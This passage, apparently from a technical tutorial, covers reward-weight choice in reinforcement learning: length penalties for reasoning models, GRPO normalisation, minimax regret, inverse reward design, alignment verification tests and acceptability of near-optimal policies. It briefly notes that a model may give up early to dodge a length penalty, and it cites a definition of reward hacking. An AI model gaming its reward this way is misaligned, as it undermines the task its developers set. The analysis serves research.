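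Very short answers aren't always a failure. Before training, all 1,319 answers to GSM8K contained a separate thinking stage. After training, only 26 did, while all 30 answers to AIME kept it. The designers wanted the model to drop the thinking on simple questions, such as one about car-wash earnings.

### When a penalty makes answers more accurate

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared several kinds of length penalty on three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. They tested all three on four sets of mathematics problems and one of them on two sets of programming problems as well. In many settings, accuracy rose with average response length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, which got 24.7% right at about 6,600 tokens with its best penalty, compared with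 19.5% at over 12,000 tokens without a penalty.

This resembles the running robot that was slower without an energy penalty than with EIPO. A model without a length penalty is trained only for accuracy, so if a penalised model is more accurate, the unpenalised one either hasn't finished learning or has learned something that doesn't carry over to the test questions. Nohara and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy still declined at long lengths when they allowed 64,000 tokens instead of 32,000, so the longest answers weren't failing merely because they reached the token limit. Accuracy also still fell at short lengths when every run had the same computing time.

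Their own explanation comes from asking the model each question many times. As chains got longer, the model's most frequent answer was correct on more questions, but a larger share of its answers differed from the most frequent one. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of attempts and gives many different wrong answers in the rest. A user who asks once will probably get a wrong answer, but one who asks 64 times and takes the most common answer will almost certainly get the right one. Leaving cost aside, the second user should prefer longer chains than the first, so the best length penalty depends on how people will use the model.

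### Does the harm fall on hard questions?

A small calculation shows why it might. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) treats accuracy as a function of the length L and subtracts a fixed penalty λ for each token. The best length is then the one at which another token would add exactly λ to the chance of a correct answer. To put numbers on this, suppose that the chance of success is 1 − exp(−L/k), where k is larger for harder questions. Setting the derivative equal to λ gives

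$$L=k\ln\frac{1}{k\lambda},\qquad \text{accuracy}=1-k\lambda,$$

as long as kλ is below 1. The accuracy lost is proportional to k, so a question that is fifty times harder loses fifty times as much. Take an easy question with k = 100 and a hard one with k = 5,000, and let the true price of 1,000 tokens be 0.02 of a correct answer.

| Penalty per 1,000 tokens | Easy: tokens | Easy: accuracy | Easy: regret | Hard: tokens | Hard: accuracy | Hard: regret |
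|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (correct) | 621 | 99.8% | 0 | 11,513 | 90% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 461 | 99% | 0.005 | 3,466 | 50% | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 391 | 98% | 0.013 | 0 | 0% | 0.67 |

At ten times the correct penalty, the model stops attempting the hard question, but its behavior on the easy one barely changes. Anyone who tested it only on easy questions would conclude the penalty was fine.

*Not All Tokens Matter* calls the stopping point under a fixed penalty premature, since accuracy would still rise with more tokens. This criticism is fair if the penalty is too high or if nobody cares how many tokens the model uses. But if 1,000 tokens really are worth 0.02 of a correct answer, stopping at 90% is optimal. The paper proposes rewarding length at first and penalising it only after accuracy stops improving. This can help a model learn, but if the final penalty stays in place and training runs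 to the optimum, the model will end up at the same length as under a fixed penalty of that size.

The experiments mostly agree with the calculation when penalties are heavy. In Ling and colleagues' results, the 7-billion-parameter model with α = 10 gave 5% fewer correct answers than the original on GSM8K, 15% fewer on MATH500 and 23% fewer on AIME. The 1.5-billion-parameter model with α = 30 was more accurate than the original on GSM8K but gave 10% fewer correct answers on MATH500 and 22% fewer on AIME. The training data could explain part of this pattern, because Ling and colleagues trained the models on nothing harder than GSM8K.

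Light penalties don't show the pattern. The 7-billion-parameter model did as well on AIME with α = 4 as it had before training. Arora and Zanette's models also adjusted to difficulty by themselves. With α = 0.2, they used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K but only 22% fewer on AIME than with no penalty in training. Nohara and colleagues' results are mixed. On AIME 2025, the hardest of their mathematics sets, two of the three models became more accurate as their answers got longer, one rising from 27.4% to 35.6% and the other from 13.3% to 21.5%. Any penalty strong enough to shorten the answers there reduced accuracy. But the same 4-billion-parameter model gained from a penalty on AIME 2024, which is also hard.

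Some researchers reduce the penalty where it would do the most harm. One method Nohara and colleagues tested multiplies the penalty for each question by the success rate on that question, so in the calculation λ falls as k rises. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes other methods. Short-RL penalises only correct answers or switches the penalty off when accuracy drops, and Light-R1 limits the reward for shortening to prevent a "length collapse" early in training.

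Another risk arises when the length penalty applies to wrong answers as well as correct ones, because a long failed attempt then scores worse than giving up at once. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a model may therefore stop early to keep the penalty small. Similarly, Mahankali and colleagues gave their robot a bonus of 200 for every time step it survived, because otherwise it could have reduced its energy penalty by ending the run.

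### The written weight and the effective weight

The weight in a reward formula can differ from the weight that acts in training, most simply because of scale. The hand-tuned penalty in Peri and colleagues' Go2 experiment had a weight of 0.0002, one-fiftieth of the 0.01 that worked for the running dog, but it multiplied squared torques on a different robot with a different task reward. Comparing the two weights therefore doesn't show which robot's designers cared more about energy. The same is true of α in language models. Under Ling and colleagues' formula with α = 10, a correct answer of 133 tokens earns 1.87 and one of 2,000 tokens earns 1.22, so the short answer only has to be right 66% as often to earn as much. With α = 1, it has to be right 94% as often.

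Engineers often divide each goal by its standard deviation so that no goal dominates, but this also changes the effective weight. Across the delivery robot's slow, normal and fast speeds, the standard deviation is 2.5 for minutes and 4.2 for energy. Suppose the designers set an energy weight of 0.4, for which normal driving is optimal, but the software first divides each quantity by its standard deviation. The effective weight is then 0.4 × 2.5/4.2 = 0.24, which is below the switching weight of 2/7, so the robot drives fast. If the software keeps updating the standard deviations during training, the effective weight will also drift as the robot tries some speeds more often than others.

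Arora and Zanette's reward rescales the length penalty automatically because it measures length in standard deviations for each question. Suppose α = 0.2 and a correct answer of average length becomes 100 tokens longer. If the lengths of the model's correct answers to that question have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the reward falls by 0.046. If the standard deviation is 3,000 tokens, the reward falls by 0.0017. The average also changes as the model learns, so a correct answer of average length receives 1 − α/2 however short the answers have become, and the pressure to shorten them continues.

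The learning algorithm itself can cause a stronger distortion. GRPO, a popular method for training reasoning models, samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the algorithm encourages each answer. Here are three groups of four answers.

| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
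|---|---|---|
| All correct, small length penalty | 1.00, 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| All correct, penalty ten times as large | 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| One wrong, small length penalty | 1.00, 0.98, 0.96, 0.00 | 0.62, 0.58, 0.53, −1.73 |

The first two groups have identical advantages, so making the penalty ten times smaller wouldn't weaken the push towards short answers at all. Arora and Zanette derive the general version. If all the answers are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the standard deviation is α/√12 and the shortest answer's advantage is

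$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}}=\sqrt{3},$$

whatever the value of α. When they trained with this normalisation, length fell fast and accuracy fell sharply with it. Ling and colleagues saw the same rapid shortening when they tried GRPO and gave it up.

In the third group, the wrong answer makes the standard deviation much larger. The rewards of the first and third answers differ by 0.04 in both groups, but their advantages differ by 0.09 in the third group and 1.79 in the first. The same written weight therefore acts about nineteen times more strongly on a question the model always gets right. This may not be what the designers want, even though such questions are easy, because a group with no wrong answers gives the model no signal that it has cut too much, and habits learned on easy questions can spread to hard ones.

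The written weight still matters after normalisation. Nohara and colleagues also divided by the group's standard deviation in their main experiments and still got a wide range of lengths by varying the penalty, presumably because many groups contained both right and wrong answers. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, attributes accuracy losses to faults like these in the learning algorithm, including biased advantages, rather than to the simplicity of the penalty. Its method normalises rewards over a whole batch of questions, among other changes, and cuts off answers that are too long. The paper reports answers more than 70% shorter, with higher accuracy than earlier methods.

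Training can penalize length even when the reward formula has no length term. Most training runs limit the number of tokens and count an answer cut off at the limit as wrong. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), training under a limit of 4,096 tokens shortened answers before anyone added a length penalty. A discount factor has a similar effect. With γ = 0.9999 per token, a reward of 1 for a correct answer falls to 0.95 after 500 tokens and 0.37 after 10,000. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* argues for discounting over a per-token penalty because a model gains nothing from giving up early, but it notes that the model may then undervalue answers that need a very long chain.

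### Letting the user choose

A developer who trains with one length penalty makes the same trade-off for every user, even though someone who wants a quick unit conversion and someone checking a proof would choose differently. Arora and Zanette's approach gives one model for each value of α, but each model needs its own training run, and α doesn't set an exact answer length.

Alternatively, a single model can take the choice as an input. The survey describes LCPO, a method from Aggarwal and Welleck that puts a target in the prompt, such as an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, and rewards the model for being correct and keeping to the target. Developers of commercial reasoning models offer a coarser effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high, that a user or programmer can change for each request.

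With an effort setting, one weight no longer has to suit everybody, but users have to choose the right trade-off themselves. They can't tell from a label such as "medium" how much accuracy they lose for each token saved, and the loss can depend heavily on the question. In the calculation above, raising the penalty from 0.02 to 0.1 reduced accuracy fifty times as much on the hard question as on the easy one. To measure the loss in their own work, users have to run a sample of their own questions at each level. The highest level is not necessarily the most accurate. Nohara and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which forcing a fixed model to reason for longer made its answers worse.

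## Choosing a policy when the right weight is uncertain

Designers rarely know the exact weight, but they can often give a range for it. Suppose the delivery robot's designers are no longer sure that a unit of energy is worth one minute, only that the right weight lies between 0.1 and 2. They still have to install a policy, and they can limit how badly it performs without first settling on a weight.

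### Checking the ends of the range

Write C_w(π) for the cost of policy π when the true energy weight is w. In terms of cost, its regret is

$$\text{regret}_w(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\bigl[C_w(\pi)-C_w(\pi')\bigr].$$

Each cost is minutes + w × energy, so each difference in the brackets is a straight line in w. At each w, the regret equals the highest of these lines, so its slope never decreases as w rises. The regret is therefore convex, and over any range it reaches its maximum at one of the ends. The designers need to compute each policy's regret only at 0.1 and 2.

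| Policy | Regret if the true weight is 0.1 | Regret if it is 2 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Normal | 1.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Fast | 0 | 14 | 14 |

Normal driving is the safest single choice because its regret compared with the best speed is at most 2 minutes per delivery, wherever in the range the right weight lies. The test requires the best policy at each end of the range. A team that can't list its policies has to train one agent at each end, and if either agent learns a poor policy, the computed regret will be too low.

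*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) uses this rule, called minimax regret, for agents whose rewards are only partly known. It compares the rule with maximin, which picks the policy with the best worst-case score. All three speeds score worst at a weight of 2 (14, 16 and 28, where lower is better), so maximin would in effect compare them only at the top of the range. It would pick slow driving, despite the possible loss of 5 at the bottom. Minimax regret penalises a policy only where another would have done better under the same weights.

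With several uncertain weights, the worst case lies at a corner of the set of possible weights. Two weights with a range each give 4 corners, and ten give 1,024. Regan and Boutilier allowed a separate uncertain reward for every action in every state, so even a problem with 10 states and 5 actions has 2⁵⁰ corners, about a quadrillion. Their algorithm keeps a short list of reward functions instead of checking every corner. It finds the policy with the lowest worst-case regret on the list, searches for the reward function that gives that policy the most regret, adds it to the list and repeats until the search finds nothing worse. The search becomes slow as problems grow, but a faster approximation gave average errors well under 10%.

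A random mixture can do slightly better than any single speed. If the robot drives slowly on 12% of trips and normally on the rest, its average regret is about 1.75 at both ends of the range.

Comparing regrets at different weights also requires a common unit. The table uses minutes, which is right if the designers know what a minute is worth and are unsure only about the value of energy. If they instead know what energy is worth and are unsure about time, the regrets should be compared in units of energy, which means dividing each one by the energy weight. At a weight of 0.1, slow driving then loses 50 units and normal driving loses 13. At a weight of 2, normal driving loses 1 and fast driving loses 7. The worst regrets are therefore 50 for slow, 13 for normal and 7 for fast, so fast driving becomes the choice with the smallest worst-case regret.

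### Planning for the average weight

If the designers can attach probabilities to the weights and care only about the average result, they need only the average weight. The average of minutes + w × energy is minutes + (average w) × energy, so the policy that is optimal for the average weight has the lowest expected cost. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about uncertain rewards in general. If every weight between 0.1 and 2 is equally likely, the average is 1.05. The expected costs are then 12.1 for slow, 11.25 for normal and 16.6 for fast, so the robot should drive normally.

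The probabilities are often hard to justify. In *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023) study medical treatment, where doctors trade a drug's benefits against its side effects. They argue that experts can usually give a reasonable range of trade-offs but not the probabilities within it, so they treat every weight in the range as equally likely. This is a convention, and the probabilities it gives depend on how one writes the weight. For example, if all values of minutes per unit of energy are equally likely, then the values of units of energy per minute are not.

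Planning for the average weight is a poor choice when the designers can't accept a large loss. Suppose the right weight is 0.2 with 95% probability and 1.7 with 5%. The average is 0.275, just below the switching weight of 2/7, so a robot that plans for the average drives fast. Its expected regret is 0.55, slightly better than the 0.625 for normal driving, but it has a 5% chance of losing 11 minutes on every delivery, while normal driving never loses more than 1.1 minutes. This loss doesn't average out over many deliveries the way traffic delays do, because the same wrong weight applies to every trip. Over a thousand trips, the total loss would be 11,000 minutes.

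Planning for the average weights also ignores how uncertain each weight is. If nobody has considered some feature of the environment, the average weight on it may be zero, and the agent will treat it as harmless.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed inverse reward design to handle such gaps. The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designers want, not as the definition of it. It assumes that they chose a reward that led to good behaviour in the environment they were designing for, and it infers which true rewards would explain that choice.

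Let ŵ be the written weights and ψ̂ the feature totals that they produce in the training environment. The model of the designers is

$$P(\hat w\mid w)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\hat\psi)}{Z(w)},$$

where w is the true weights and β measures how reliably the designers choose. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward they could have written, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Multiplying by the prior probability of w, and rescaling, gives the posterior, the probability of each true reward given the written one.

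Suppose the true reward weight for the delivery robot is 0.1, 1 or 2, each equally likely at first. The designers could have written 0.2, 0.5 or 1.5, which lead to fast, normal and slow driving respectively.

| Written weight | β | Probability that the true weight is 0.1 | That it is 1 | That it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 20% | 69% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 70% | 25% | 5% |

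Writing 0.5 is good evidence for a true weight of 1, because it leads to normal driving. The exact number hardly matters, since 1.2 in place of 0.5 on the list would have produced the same driving and the same probabilities. The second row shows the method's weakness. If the designers write 0.2 by mistake when the right weight is 1, the robot becomes almost certain of the wrong answer, because it assumes that they wanted the fast driving they got. A lower β makes it less certain but doesn't change its best guess. Inverse reward design therefore helps with weights that training didn't test, but does little about a wrong weight that already causes bad behaviour in training.

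Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested that case in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot has to reach a target. The training maps contained dirt and grass but no lava, and the designers' reward contained no useful information about lava. Any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the posterior left that weight highly uncertain. The robot chose routes by their worst reward over a sample of weights from the posterior. On test maps with 5% lava, it avoided the lava reliably when it had a sensor for each terrain type, while a robot that took the written reward literally often drove into it.

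In a harder version, the robot had only 50 numbers describing each square and no lava sensor. It still largely avoided lava when the designers fitted the reward directly to those numbers. All the methods did worse when the designers first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

Unlike regret, cautious planning depends on where each feature's zero is set. Adding the same constant to a feature on every route doesn't change which route has the best average, but it can change which has the best worst case. If an engineer sets one option's features to zero, that option scores zero under every weight, so the robot picks it unless another option scores above zero under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and measuring rewards against typical behaviour in training worked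 best. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparing against baseline features as one way to compute a cautious policy.

A cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they expected the posterior to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer next. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops that idea under the same assumption about how designers choose rewards.

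### Preparing several policies

If the designers will know the right weight by the time the robot starts work, they can prepare a policy for each possibility and choose later. The convex coverage set introduced earlier contains an optimal policy for any weights. Alegre and colleagues build it with optimistic linear support, which decides which weights to train on next. On the delivery robot, the method runs as follows:

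1. It trains at the extremes. If only time counts, the result is fast driving, and if only energy counts, slow driving.
2. It finds the weight at which the policies so far tie, called a corner weight. Slow and fast tie at an energy weight of 0.6, where both cost 11.2.
3. It trains there and finds normal driving, which costs 9, so it adds normal to the set.
4. It trains at the new corner weights, 2/7 and 4/3, finds nothing better and stops.

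Five training runs are enough to cover every weight. The method can ignore the weights between corner weights for the same reason that the endpoint test works. Between two neighbouring corner weights, one prepared policy is the best of the set throughout the interval, so the set's regret is convex there and is highest at one of the two ends. In larger problems with many corner weights, the method starts with those where an optimistic estimate leaves the most room for improvement.

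Alegre and colleagues prove that once the set is complete, the agent can act optimally for any new weights without further training. It does so with generalised policy improvement, Barreto and colleagues' procedure for reusing old policies, which can also make up for missing ones. In Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid game in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it, combining just three trained policies recovered the whole set. A competing method repeatedly trained for the reward on which its current policies did worst. It stopped learning once it had solved the hardest case, and its set did worse on average over random weights.

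A complete set may contain more policies than a team can test or get approved. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, ask which k policies to prepare if the true environment becomes known just before use. One of their examples is a rescue team that has to practise its plans before it learns which roads a disaster has blocked. The candidate environments can differ in both rewards and dynamics. Finding the best set is NP-hard even for a single policy, but their algorithm solves moderately sized problems exactly. On all their benchmarks, adding a second policy reduced worst-case regret more than any later addition, often to nearly zero.

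The delivery robot gains less from a second policy. Over the range from 0.1 to 2, the worst regret is 2 with normal alone, 1.3 with slow and normal, and zero with all three. Slow and fast would be a bad pair, with no regret at either end of the range but a regret of 2.2 at a weight of 0.6, where normal is best. The endpoint test therefore works for one policy but not for a set. If a team gave an algorithm like that of Lutz and colleagues only the two ends as candidate environments, the algorithm might return the worst pair and report zero regret.

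Prepared policies can also fail when the environment changes. Nikulski and colleagues train a network that takes the reward weights and the weights describing the dynamics as separate inputs. They tested it on the small grid described earlier, with 620 combinations of step penalty and randomness. After training on four combinations, it chose the right action in 93.6% of states, compared with 86.7% for an older method trained on the same four but without an input for the dynamics. Both methods received the true reward weights for each test, and the new method also received the true dynamics. In practice, users would have to estimate these values.

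Sharma and colleagues build a model of the patient instead of a set of policies. They choose a simple model that leads to good treatment under today's weights and, on average, across the range of weights doctors might want later. When the weights change, a doctor can plan again with the same model. Sharma and colleagues report that this model leads to better decisions under new weights than models fitted only to predict the data or only to suit the current reward.

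### Checking an agent with a few questions

Designers who buy or inherit a trained agent may want to know whether its reward agrees with theirs. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare checking this to giving a driving test. They call a policy ε-value aligned if its regret is at most ε from every possible starting state, and look for the shortest test that separates aligned agents from misaligned ones.

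Their method uses the half-spaces from the theorem by Ng and Russell. The tester finds the optimal policy for the human's reward and writes down one inequality for each comparison between an optimal action and a worse one. An agent passes if its own weights satisfy them all. Most of the inequalities are redundant, and removing those leaves a short test. The tester can also ask the agent to choose between two courses of action. For a delivery robot with a true weight of 1, two questions are enough:

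- Would it rather take 6 minutes and 5 units of energy, or 4 minutes and 12 units?
- Would it rather take 6 minutes and 5 units, or 10 minutes and 2 units?

A robot that prefers the 6-minute trip both times has an energy weight between 2/7 and 4/3. The robot trained with a weight of 0.2 would fail the first question. If the designers can accept a regret of 2, they can drop the second question, since its two answers differ by only 1 in true cost.

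Brown and colleagues prove that a robot that passes such a test is exactly aligned if it behaves optimally for its own reward and that reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the human's. On a grid with an island surrounded by water, it was enough to ask whether the robot preferred finishing to wandering and crossing land to crossing water. They also prove that two tests can cover every environment with the same states and reward, but the tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's whole policy in it.

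The assumption of optimal behaviour matters because a badly trained robot may answer both delivery questions correctly and still drive slowly. The questions test its reward, not its driving. If the tester can only watch what the robot does, a finite test can't prove exact alignment.

The tester also needs to know the right answers, so designers who are unsure whether the weight is 0.1 or 2 first have to answer some comparisons themselves. Brown and colleagues built tests from such answers in a driving simulator with an artificial human. The best tests were 100% accurate, and one of these used only six questions selected from 100 answers. In a pilot study with real people, the resulting test was 72% accurate.

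### When a better weight is worth its cost

Information about the weight is valuable only if it might change the choice of policy. Suppose again that every energy weight between 0.1 and 2 is equally likely. Without more information, the designers choose normal driving, which has an average cost of 11.25. If they learned the exact weight first, they could always pick the best speed, and the average cost would be 10.84. So a study of the weight can be worth at most 0.41 minutes per delivery.

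*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the best achievable utility is a convex function of the decision-maker's beliefs, so learning the truth never lowers it on average. This is the general reason the second figure can't be worse than the first. A single yes-or-no question can provide most of the gain from learning the truth, or none of it.

| Question about the energy weight | Policy if yes | Policy if no | Average saving per delivery (minutes) |
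|---|---|---|---|
| Is it above 4/3? | Slow | Normal | 0.35 |
| Is it above 1.05? | Slow | Normal | 0.29 |
| Is it above 2/7? | Normal | Fast | 0.06 |
| Is it above 0.5? | Normal | Normal | 0 |

The most useful question is about a switching weight, where the best policy changes. Asking whether the weight is above 0.5, the middle of the range, would narrow the range but would not help the designers, because they would choose normal driving after either answer. The most useful question also lowers the worst-case regret from 2 to 1.3, while the question about 2/7 leaves it at 2.

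Regan and Boutilier found the same pattern in larger problems. Each question was whether the reward for some action in some state was above a certain value, and each answer halved the range for that reward. One strategy always asked about the widest range, while another gave priority to rewards that the current policy, or its strongest rival, would collect often. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, the second strategy brought the worst-case regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, while about 68% of the original uncertainty remained. The first strategy cut the uncertainty to about 16% but reduced regret more slowly. In a problem about allocating computing resources, with 900 combinations of state and action, 200 questions covering only 12% of the combinations reduced regret almost to zero.

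Regan and Boutilier count questions but don't account for their cost. For the delivery robot, suppose that finding out whether the weight is above 4/3 takes a customer survey that costs as much as 60 minutes of delivery time. The answer saves 0.35 minutes per trip, so the survey recovers its cost after 171 deliveries. Over 1,000 deliveries it saves 351 minutes, a net gain of 291. A full study that found the exact weight at a cost of 300 minutes would save 414, a net gain of only 114, so the survey is the better choice. For a robot that will make 100 deliveries, neither is worth the cost.

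These figures assume the survey's answer is right. If the survey gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whatever the true weight, its value falls from 0.35 to 0.20 minutes per delivery, and it takes about 307 deliveries to be worth running. If it is wrong more than about 23% of the time, the designers should ignore it and keep driving normally, because driving slowly when the weight is low is a worse mistake than driving normally when it is high.

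## When a near-optimal policy is acceptable

A company that will use its delivery robot for only 100 trips may sensibly decide not to study the energy weight. It must then decide whether its policy, which may not be optimal, is good enough. It could accept any near-optimal policy, meaning one whose regret on the true objective is at most a stated tolerance, ε. People also use other standards, and a policy can meet one while failing another.

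### Four standards for one robot

Suppose the designers tolerate a regret of 2 minutes per delivery. Their current drivers split their trips evenly between normal and fast speeds, at an average true cost of 13.5. The designers also set fixed thresholds of at most 9 minutes and at most 12 units of energy on an ordinary day. The robot must never run out of power. Its battery holds 20 units, and on the coldest days every speed uses twice its usual energy.

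| Speed | Regret at most 2? | Better than current practice? | Within both thresholds? | Enough battery on the coldest day? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Yes (1) | Yes (12) | No (10 minutes) | Yes (4 units) |
| Normal | Yes (0) | Yes (11) | Yes | Yes (10 units) |
| Fast | No (5) | No (16) | Yes | No (24 units) |

Slow and fast driving get opposite results in every column. If we used only the thresholds, we would accept fast driving and reject slow driving, even though slow driving has a much lower true cost.

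To check whether a policy's regret is within tolerance, designers need an estimate of the best achievable value, which they rarely have. Comparing the policy with current practice takes only two measurements, but the result depends on how good current practice is, as with Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both approaches, defining safety relative to a reference action, which can come from an existing policy, and bounding the regret of the learned policy.

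Fixed thresholds follow Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means looking for an option that is good enough on every goal instead of the best on one. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2026) cites Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior* and gives the example of driving, where people want to arrive within a certain time, safely, comfortably and legally, rather than as fast as possible. With thresholds, designers don't have to decide how much energy a minute is worth, but the thresholds can be impossible to meet. For example, none of the three speeds takes at most 5 minutes and 6 units of energy. In contrast, some policy always comes within a positive tolerance of the best achievable value.

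The worst-case standard matters when a good average is not enough. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2017) argues that for a decision made only once, a sensible aim is to reach a certain level of satisfaction with high probability. Used alone, though, a worst-case standard favours doing nothing. For example, a robot can avoid running out of battery by never leaving the depot. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as one extreme in safety-critical fields such as medicine. The other extreme is to maximise expected utility and accept a significant chance of a poor outcome.

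### The case for keeping a pseudo-optimal policy

Take a second company, whose customers set no deadline. It trained its robot with an energy weight of 1.5 when the right weight was 1, so the robot drives slowly and has a regret of 1. Retraining and retesting it would cost the equivalent of 200 minutes, and the company has 100 deliveries to make. The case for keeping the robot has five premises:

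1. Its regret is small for every plausible weight.
2. It meets any hard limits, which the company checks separately.
3. Its losses are bounded and reversible, and they don't mount up over many copies or long use.
4. The company has measured it on the true objective, under the conditions in which it will work.
5. Improving the weight would cost more than it would gain.

If all five conditions hold, the company loses little by keeping the robot and would lose more by correcting it. This conclusion doesn't depend on 1.5 being the right weight.

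### Whose weights count as plausible

Suppose the company considers any energy weight between 0.8 and 1.6 plausible. Slow driving has a regret of 1.6 at the bottom of that range and 0 at the top, so by the endpoint test it stays within the tolerance of 2 throughout. If the range went down to 0.5, the regret would reach 2.5 and exceed the tolerance. Regret equals the tolerance at a weight of 2/3, so the company needs good reason to rule out lower weights.

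A range can be accurate for the company and still omit costs to other people. Suppose each minute the robot spends on a narrow pavement delays passers-by for a total of 2 minutes. Slow driving takes 4 minutes longer than normal, so passers-by lose 8 more minutes per delivery, while the company loses only 1. If the objective counted everyone's time equally, a minute of driving would cost 3. The costs would then be 32 for slow, 23 for normal and 24 for fast, giving slow driving a regret of 9.

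The passers-by didn't choose this trade-off, and they gain nothing from the energy it saves. The company would not discover this problem by asking its managers more carefully what a unit of energy is worth to them. It has to find out who is harmed, and then either count that harm in the objective or agree on a limit with the people affected.

### Limits that regret can hide

Regret adds all the goals together, so a gain on one can hide a violated limit on another. If the second company's customers introduced a 9-minute deadline, slow driving would miss it on every trip and still have a regret of only 1. The designers would have to check the deadline separately.

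They could also change the training reward so that a slightly imperfect agent still respects the limit. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, assume that an agent may settle on any deterministic policy that scores less than ε below the best on its training reward. They look for the smallest change to the reward that makes every such policy admissible while keeping performance on the original reward high.

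With the correct weight of 1 and ε = 2, the robot might settle on normal driving, which costs 11, or slow driving, which costs 12. The smallest change that rules out slow driving lowers the training cost of normal driving to 10.5 and raises that of slow driving to 12.5, which widens the gap to 2. Banihashem and colleagues measure the size of a change by the square root of the sum of the squared cost changes, so two changes of 0.5 count as smaller than one change of 1.

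This calculation is easy because each delivery is a single choice. When actions affect later states, the number of admissible policies can grow exponentially, and Banihashem and colleagues prove that even approximating the smallest change is NP-hard. A designer with a large problem will probably have to accept a bigger change than necessary or block the forbidden actions directly.

### Rare, permanent and multiplied losses

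Suppose the slow robot can save a minute on every delivery by crossing a car park, but on one trip in 10,000 it hits somebody there. The designers count that harm as equivalent to 15,000 minutes of delay. The expected harm is therefore 1.5 minutes per trip, which is 0.5 more than the shortcut saves, so the robot's regret rises to 1.5. The policy is still within the tolerance of 2, even though it occasionally injures people.

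The loss is also irreversible. If the company discovers that its robot drives too slowly, it can raise the speed the next day, but it can't undo an injury. Some designers would refuse to assign a numerical value to an injury at all. They could instead set a hard limit on the probability of a collision, under the second premise.

Whether a near-optimal policy is acceptable also depends on how often it is used. The chance of a collision in 100 deliveries is about 1%, but a fleet that makes 2,000 deliveries a day would have a collision every five days on average.

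Some losses grow faster than the number of copies. A district that needs 60 deliveries an hour has an average of 6 robots on the road if they drive normally and 10 if they drive slowly. If its pavements have room for only 8, slow driving will cause jams that delay everyone, including the other robots, and testing one robot on an empty street would not reveal this.

### Measuring the policy in use

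The company can't use its training score to confirm that slow driving is acceptable, because slow driving is the best policy under the faulty weight. Instead, it has to record minutes and energy and apply the weights it endorses.

The evaluation must also use accurate instruments. If it used the meter that misses most of the cooling fan's consumption, for example, it would repeat the error in the reward, and fast driving would pass.

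Tests can also understate a policy's regret if they don't cover all the conditions the robot will face. In mild weather, normal driving has no regret. On the coldest days, when energy use doubles, normal driving has a cost of 16 and slow driving 14. If the company approved the robot for normal driving after summer tests, its regret on those days is 2.

Averages from a short test reveal little about rare harm. A trial of 1,000 deliveries through the car park would show the shortcut saving a minute every time, but it has about a 90% chance of showing no collision. The company would need about 30,000 deliveries without a collision to be 95% confident that collisions are rarer than one in 10,000.

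Testers can also actively search for failures. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) counts a single run as faulty if its total reward falls below a preset threshold, so a terrible run is counted even when the average reward is good. But if that reward is a flawed proxy, testers will miss the failures it doesn't penalise.

### The cheapest repair

Slow driving has a regret of at most 1.6 minutes per trip, so the second company can gain at most 160 minutes over 100 deliveries by replacing it. Retraining would take 200 minutes, which is more than the company could gain, so the fifth premise seems to hold.

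The case for keeping a near-optimal policy fails if there is a quicker repair. Suppose an engineer can set a minimum speed by hand in 10 minutes, which forces the robot to drive normally. If the true weight is 1, this saves 100 minutes over the 100 deliveries, a net gain of 90 minutes. The engineer doesn't need to know the exact weight, because normal driving is better than slow driving at any weight below 4/3. A team that compares doing nothing with only the slowest repair will keep policies it should have fixed.

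### Training on tests instead of a reward

Yu and colleagues build thresholds into training itself. In their method, test-driven reinforcement learning, designers write two kinds of test, both of which apply to a whole run. A pass-fail test defines success, such as arriving within 9 minutes. An indicative test returns a number, such as the minutes taken, which helps the agent improve before it can pass. Training repeats four steps:

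1. The agent acts, and the algorithm records its runs.
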